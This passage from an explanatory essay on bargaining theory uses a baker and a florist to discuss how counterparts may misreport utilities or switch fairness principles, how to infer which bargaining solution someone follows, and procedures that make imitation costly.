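Padding also raises this total. In Game 4, a florist who follows the Nash solution and pads by 6 demands 36 as player 1 and, because of the limit, 20 as player 2. The self-serving florist makes the same demands. Their demands differ in Game 1, where all three solutions prescribe 30, so the self-serving florist demands 30 while the padder demands 36. With a σ of 5, telling them apart takes about four negotiations.

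### Lying about preferences

Economists have studied a related problem, in which both parties know that the Nash solution will decide the outcome but can lie about their utilities. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) proved the basic result for the division of a single good, and Gómez (2003) explains it in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. If the parties can't claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming to be indifferent to it, whatever the other reports. For money, this means reporting a utility proportional to the amount.

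In the earlier example with 60 euros, the baker's utility was proportional to money and the florist's was its square root. The Nash solution divides the money where one more euro would raise both utilities by the same percentage. At 30 euros each, an extra euro would raise the florist's utility by only half as large a percentage as the baker's, so the solution gives her only 20 euros. If she falsely reports that her utility is proportional to money, she gets 30. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same lie raises her share from about 23 euros to 30.

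When both parties report proportional utilities, they split the money equally whatever their true utilities are. Gómez points out that this favours the more risk-averse party, who has more room to lie. With these false reports, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give the equal split, so an observer can't tell which one produced it.

The egalitarian solution is easier to exploit because it depends on the scale of each party's utility. If the florist convinces the baker that a euro is worth half as much to her as to him, she gets 40 of the 60 euros, and if she convinces him it is worth a tenth as much, she gets about 55. A baker who tries to accommodate an egalitarian should therefore not let her decide how their utilities are compared.

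Gómez then lets the parties claim to enjoy risk too. If their claims are too extreme to be compatible, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Many divisions are possible in equilibrium, as long as each party does at least as well as with the coin toss. In the 60-euro example, the florist could get anything from 15 to 30. Whoever can credibly commit to a claim first can choose the division within that range.

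When there are several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they prefer. Suppose the council gave both traders the same number of vouchers, priced weekday and weekend hours so that all the hours sold, and let each trader buy what they truly liked best. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that any such allocation is also an equilibrium outcome when the traders lie about their utilities and a bargaining solution divides the hours. The result holds for a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

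*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends this to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would, including the egalitarian solution if it is defined to waste nothing. Kıbrıs also shows that when two parties divide private goods, equilibria in which both report proportional utilities lead only to market allocations of this kind. An observer can then learn something about the traders' true preferences from the outcome, but nothing about which rule produced it. Other equilibria exist, and Kıbrıs notes that lying can lead to agreements that waste possible gains.

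### People who favour the principle that suits them

A person can also behave like the self-serving florist without planning to deceive anyone. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, studied 60 Oxford students over 20 rounds. In each round, the students earned tokens by unscrambling words, and each then had a 50% chance of losing half of them. Randomly matched students separately decided how to divide their pair's remaining tokens. They got no feedback between rounds, and the experimenter paid out one randomly chosen decision per pair.

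Ubeda compared students' decisions with the three ideals from the earlier Norwegian study: equal shares, shares in proportion to work, and each person keeping what was left of their own earnings. The students took everything in 43% of decisions. Twenty-one students took everything in at least 17 of the 20 rounds, and seven split equally that often. Nobody applied either of the other two ideals as consistently.

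When a decision matched one of the ideals, that ideal was usually the one that paid the student most. This was true of 61% of the equal splits, 83% of the divisions by work and 88% of the divisions by remaining earnings. One student reported that they "did all three depending on the situation". Some matches may be coincidences, because a student who takes somewhat more than half without following any ideal can match a division by work only when that division favours them.

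*Self-interest and fairness* (Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido, 2011) also found that people chose whichever principle paid them most in a game that rewarded the two players' effort at different rates. The Norwegian study found no clear sign of such switching. The baker should therefore keep the self-serving type on his list but not assume that everyone is that type.

These experiments can't show whether people believed in the principles they used. *Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021) removed the motive to pretend by having 372 participants in an online experiment divide points between two people in another group, with no effect on their own division. In one choice, participants had to trade equality for a larger total, with options ranging from 200 points each to 990 for one person and 10 for the other. In the other, they chose between equality and rewarding the person whose good estimate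 had earned the points.

Each participant also had a role in a similar pair, whose points strangers would divide. When choosing for others, participants tended to favour the principle that would have helped someone in their own role, and they tended to guess that other people would choose it too. They had nothing to gain from this, so Neuber concludes that the bias was sincere and largely unconscious.

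A sincerely biased florist and a calculating one can make identical demands, and observing each of them in both roles will reveal her inconsistency, but they respond differently to attempts to correct it. The calculating florist will behave consistently if the penalty for inconsistency is large enough. The biased florist may not notice that she is inconsistent, and if asked what she thinks is fair, she will give an honest answer that still depends on her role.

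It may help to ask the counterpart what she considers fair before she knows her role. Neuber cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues on settling a legal dispute, in which participants' views of fairness showed no significant bias if they read the case before learning which side they were on. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely the same results.

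### Why an adaptable observer is exploitable

Suppose the baker favours the Nash solution in Game 2 and the florist favours the egalitarian one. Each can insist on their favourite or be willing to adapt. If both are willing to adapt, a coin toss decides whose solution they use.

| | Florist insists | Florist adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Baker insists | (0, 0) | (30, 15) |
| Baker adapts | (20, 20) | (25, 17.5) on average |

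If the florist insists, the baker gains 20 by adapting, which prevents a breakdown. But if she knows he will adapt, she has a reason to insist, because she gets 20 by insisting and only 17.5 by adapting too. If he can't tell which kind of florist he faces, he should insist only if he thinks fewer than one in five florists would insist.

Stastny and colleagues describe this trade-off for trained agents and note that an agent doesn't avoid it by favouring its own preferred solution. Suppose the baker reconsiders after every clash but returns to the Nash solution nine times out of ten. If the florist insists on the egalitarian solution, they both wait ten rounds on average for a deal.

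*An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2022) tested a similar situation in which one player kept proposing divisions of chips until the other accepted. Some people refuse anything less than equal payoffs. If the proposer can't rule out that the responder is one of them, a selfish responder can profit by refusing too, because each refusal makes a better offer more likely. The theory predicts that patient players will agree on equal payoffs almost at once. Behaviour in the experiment closely matched this prediction, including when chips were worth more to the proposer. An observer who saw only these agreements would greatly overestimate how many responders cared about equality.

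### Making imitation expensive

The baker can make imitation less attractive by having the florist play both roles equally often and going along with a solution only if it fits her demands in both. The table shows the traders' total payoffs if they play Games 2 to 5 once in each role and the baker always gives the florist what she asks for.

| Solution the florist invokes | Florist's total | Baker's total |
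|---|---|---|
| Nash | 195 | 195 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 193 | 193 |
| Egalitarian | 180 | 180 |
| Whichever pays her most | 226 | 152 |

If the florist has to be consistent, she can't do better than the baker, whichever solution she pretends to follow. If she is selfish, she would choose the Nash solution because it gives the two of them the largest total.

This protection depends on the roles staying balanced. In Game 2, a counterpart gains more by imitating an egalitarian than by following the Nash solution if she is player 2 more than two thirds of the time. A short test at the start adds little protection. Pretending to be egalitarian as player 1 in two test negotiations lowers her payoff by 20 in total, but she recovers this in four months if she is player 2 from then on.

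The baker could instead refuse to adapt until he is 95% sure that she is egalitarian. In Game 2 with a σ of 5, this takes about six negotiations, and none of them ends in a deal if both traders insist. A selfish florist gives up the 90 she could have had by accepting the Nash agreement, and then needs 18 months to recover it at an extra 5 a month. Waiting therefore deters her only if she expects the partnership to be short. It also costs the baker 120 compared with adapting at once, and it doesn't make the inference more reliable, because a good imitator's demands have the same likelihood as an egalitarian's. He can be 95% sure only that she is either egalitarian or imitating one.

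The baker would lose less by adapting only some of the time. Suppose he accepts a demand for 20 with a probability of 70% and otherwise walks away, but always accepts a demand for 15. A florist who cares only about her average payoff demands 15, because demanding 20 gets her an average of 14. One who still demands 20 is probably sincere, so the baker can again infer her solution from her demand. However, three in ten negotiations with sincere egalitarians fail. The baker also has to stick to his policy. Once only sincere egalitarians demand 20, he will be tempted to accept every time, and if the florist expects that, she again does better by imitating them. Sticking to the policy may be easier for a program whose policy the florist can inspect than for a person.

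The baker can also ask the florist to commit to a solution before a coin toss decides their roles. In Game 2, the Nash solution gives her 22.5 on average and the egalitarian solution gives her 20, so she gives up 2.5 on average by choosing the egalitarian one, which makes that choice better evidence of a principle. The commitment has to be binding, since many of the students who chose a rule in advance in Pham and colleagues' experiment later tried to bargain for something else. She should also make it before she knows her role. Otherwise, she can commit to the egalitarian solution as player 2 and leave the baker to choose between 20 and nothing, which is the first-mover advantage that Gómez describes.

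Another approach is to let both parties name any solution but design the procedure so that neither gains by naming a self-serving one. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a game in which each player names a solution. If the two solutions select different agreements, the procedure removes every agreement that gives a player more than their own solution gave them, then applies both solutions to the agreements that remain. It repeats these steps for as long as the selected agreements differ.

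Suppose that in Game 4 the baker names Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives him 36, and the florist names Nash, which gives her 15. The first cut caps his payoff at 36 and hers at 15, which lowers what his solution gives him to 32.7. The next two cuts lower it to 31.3 and then 30.6, and further cuts bring it closer to the 30 he gets under the Nash solution. The florist's solution selects the same agreement after every cut, because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and the cuts never remove the Nash agreement. In equilibrium, both players name the Nash solution.

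The egalitarian solution also satisfies independence, so if one player named it and the other named Nash in Game 4, neither would ever move. Van Damme's game avoids this by allowing only solutions that are invariant to rescaling. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) describes a version that allows every solution and still supports Nash. These procedures can settle a dispute over principles, but they don't help with inference, because players who name the Nash solution for strategic reasons reveal nothing about what they consider fair.

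### When the solution really changes

A counterpart can also change her solution honestly. The florist and the baker may each be trying to infer the other's solution. Suppose the baker starts with Nash and the florist with egalitarian, and each adopts the other's solution after a failed negotiation in Game 2. He now claims 20 hours and she claims 30, which leaves 10 hours unused. If both switch back, their claims conflict again. One of them can end the cycle by keeping the same solution for a few months, or both can decide at random whether to switch.

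Ordinary updating handles a change of solution badly because it gives old offers as much weight as new ones. Suppose the florist follows the Nash solution for ten negotiations of Game 2 and then switches to the egalitarian solution. With a σ of 5, her first ten demands add about 5 nats of evidence for Nash. Each later demand removes half a nat, so the baker won't consider the egalitarian solution more likely until the eleventh demand after the switch.

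One remedy is to assume a small probability h that she switches between negotiations. With two candidate solutions, the baker adjusts his probability p for Nash before each new demand:

new p = (1 − h)·p + h·(1 − p)

He then updates on the demand as usual. If h is 5% and p is 90%, the adjustment lowers p to 86%. The adjustment also keeps a solution's probability from getting stuck near zero, which was the problem in the earlier example of a partner who alternated between two types.

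The other remedy is to give old demands less weight. The baker can multiply the logarithm of his odds by 0.9 before adding the evidence from each new demand, so that a demand from ten negotiations ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The next table compares the methods when the baker starts at even odds and every demand is exactly what the florist's current solution prescribes.

| Method | Demands to reach 90% for Nash | Demands after the change until egalitarian leads | Highest probability for a solution that never changes |
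|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 5 | 11 | approaches 100% |
| 5% switching probability | 7 | 4 | 93% |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 99% |

Both remedies detect the change in less than half the time, but they slow the first identification and limit how sure the baker can become. With a 5% switching probability, even a long run of typical demands in Game 2 would never make him 95% sure, the level he wanted before adapting, so he would need a game that separates the solutions better. Discounting also makes him more sensitive to noise. With realistic errors, he would favour the wrong solution about 1.5% of the time, no matter how long the florist kept to the same one.

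The switching probability should reflect how often people in the florist's position change their minds. If he sets it too high, a self-serving florist's convenient changes of principle will look like ordinary ones. He can check whether the changes favour her. If honest changes are as likely to lower her payoff as to raise it, the chance that five in a row raise it is about 3%. Changes that coincide with a change of role are especially suspicious, since a florist who has really become egalitarian should remain so when she is player 1.
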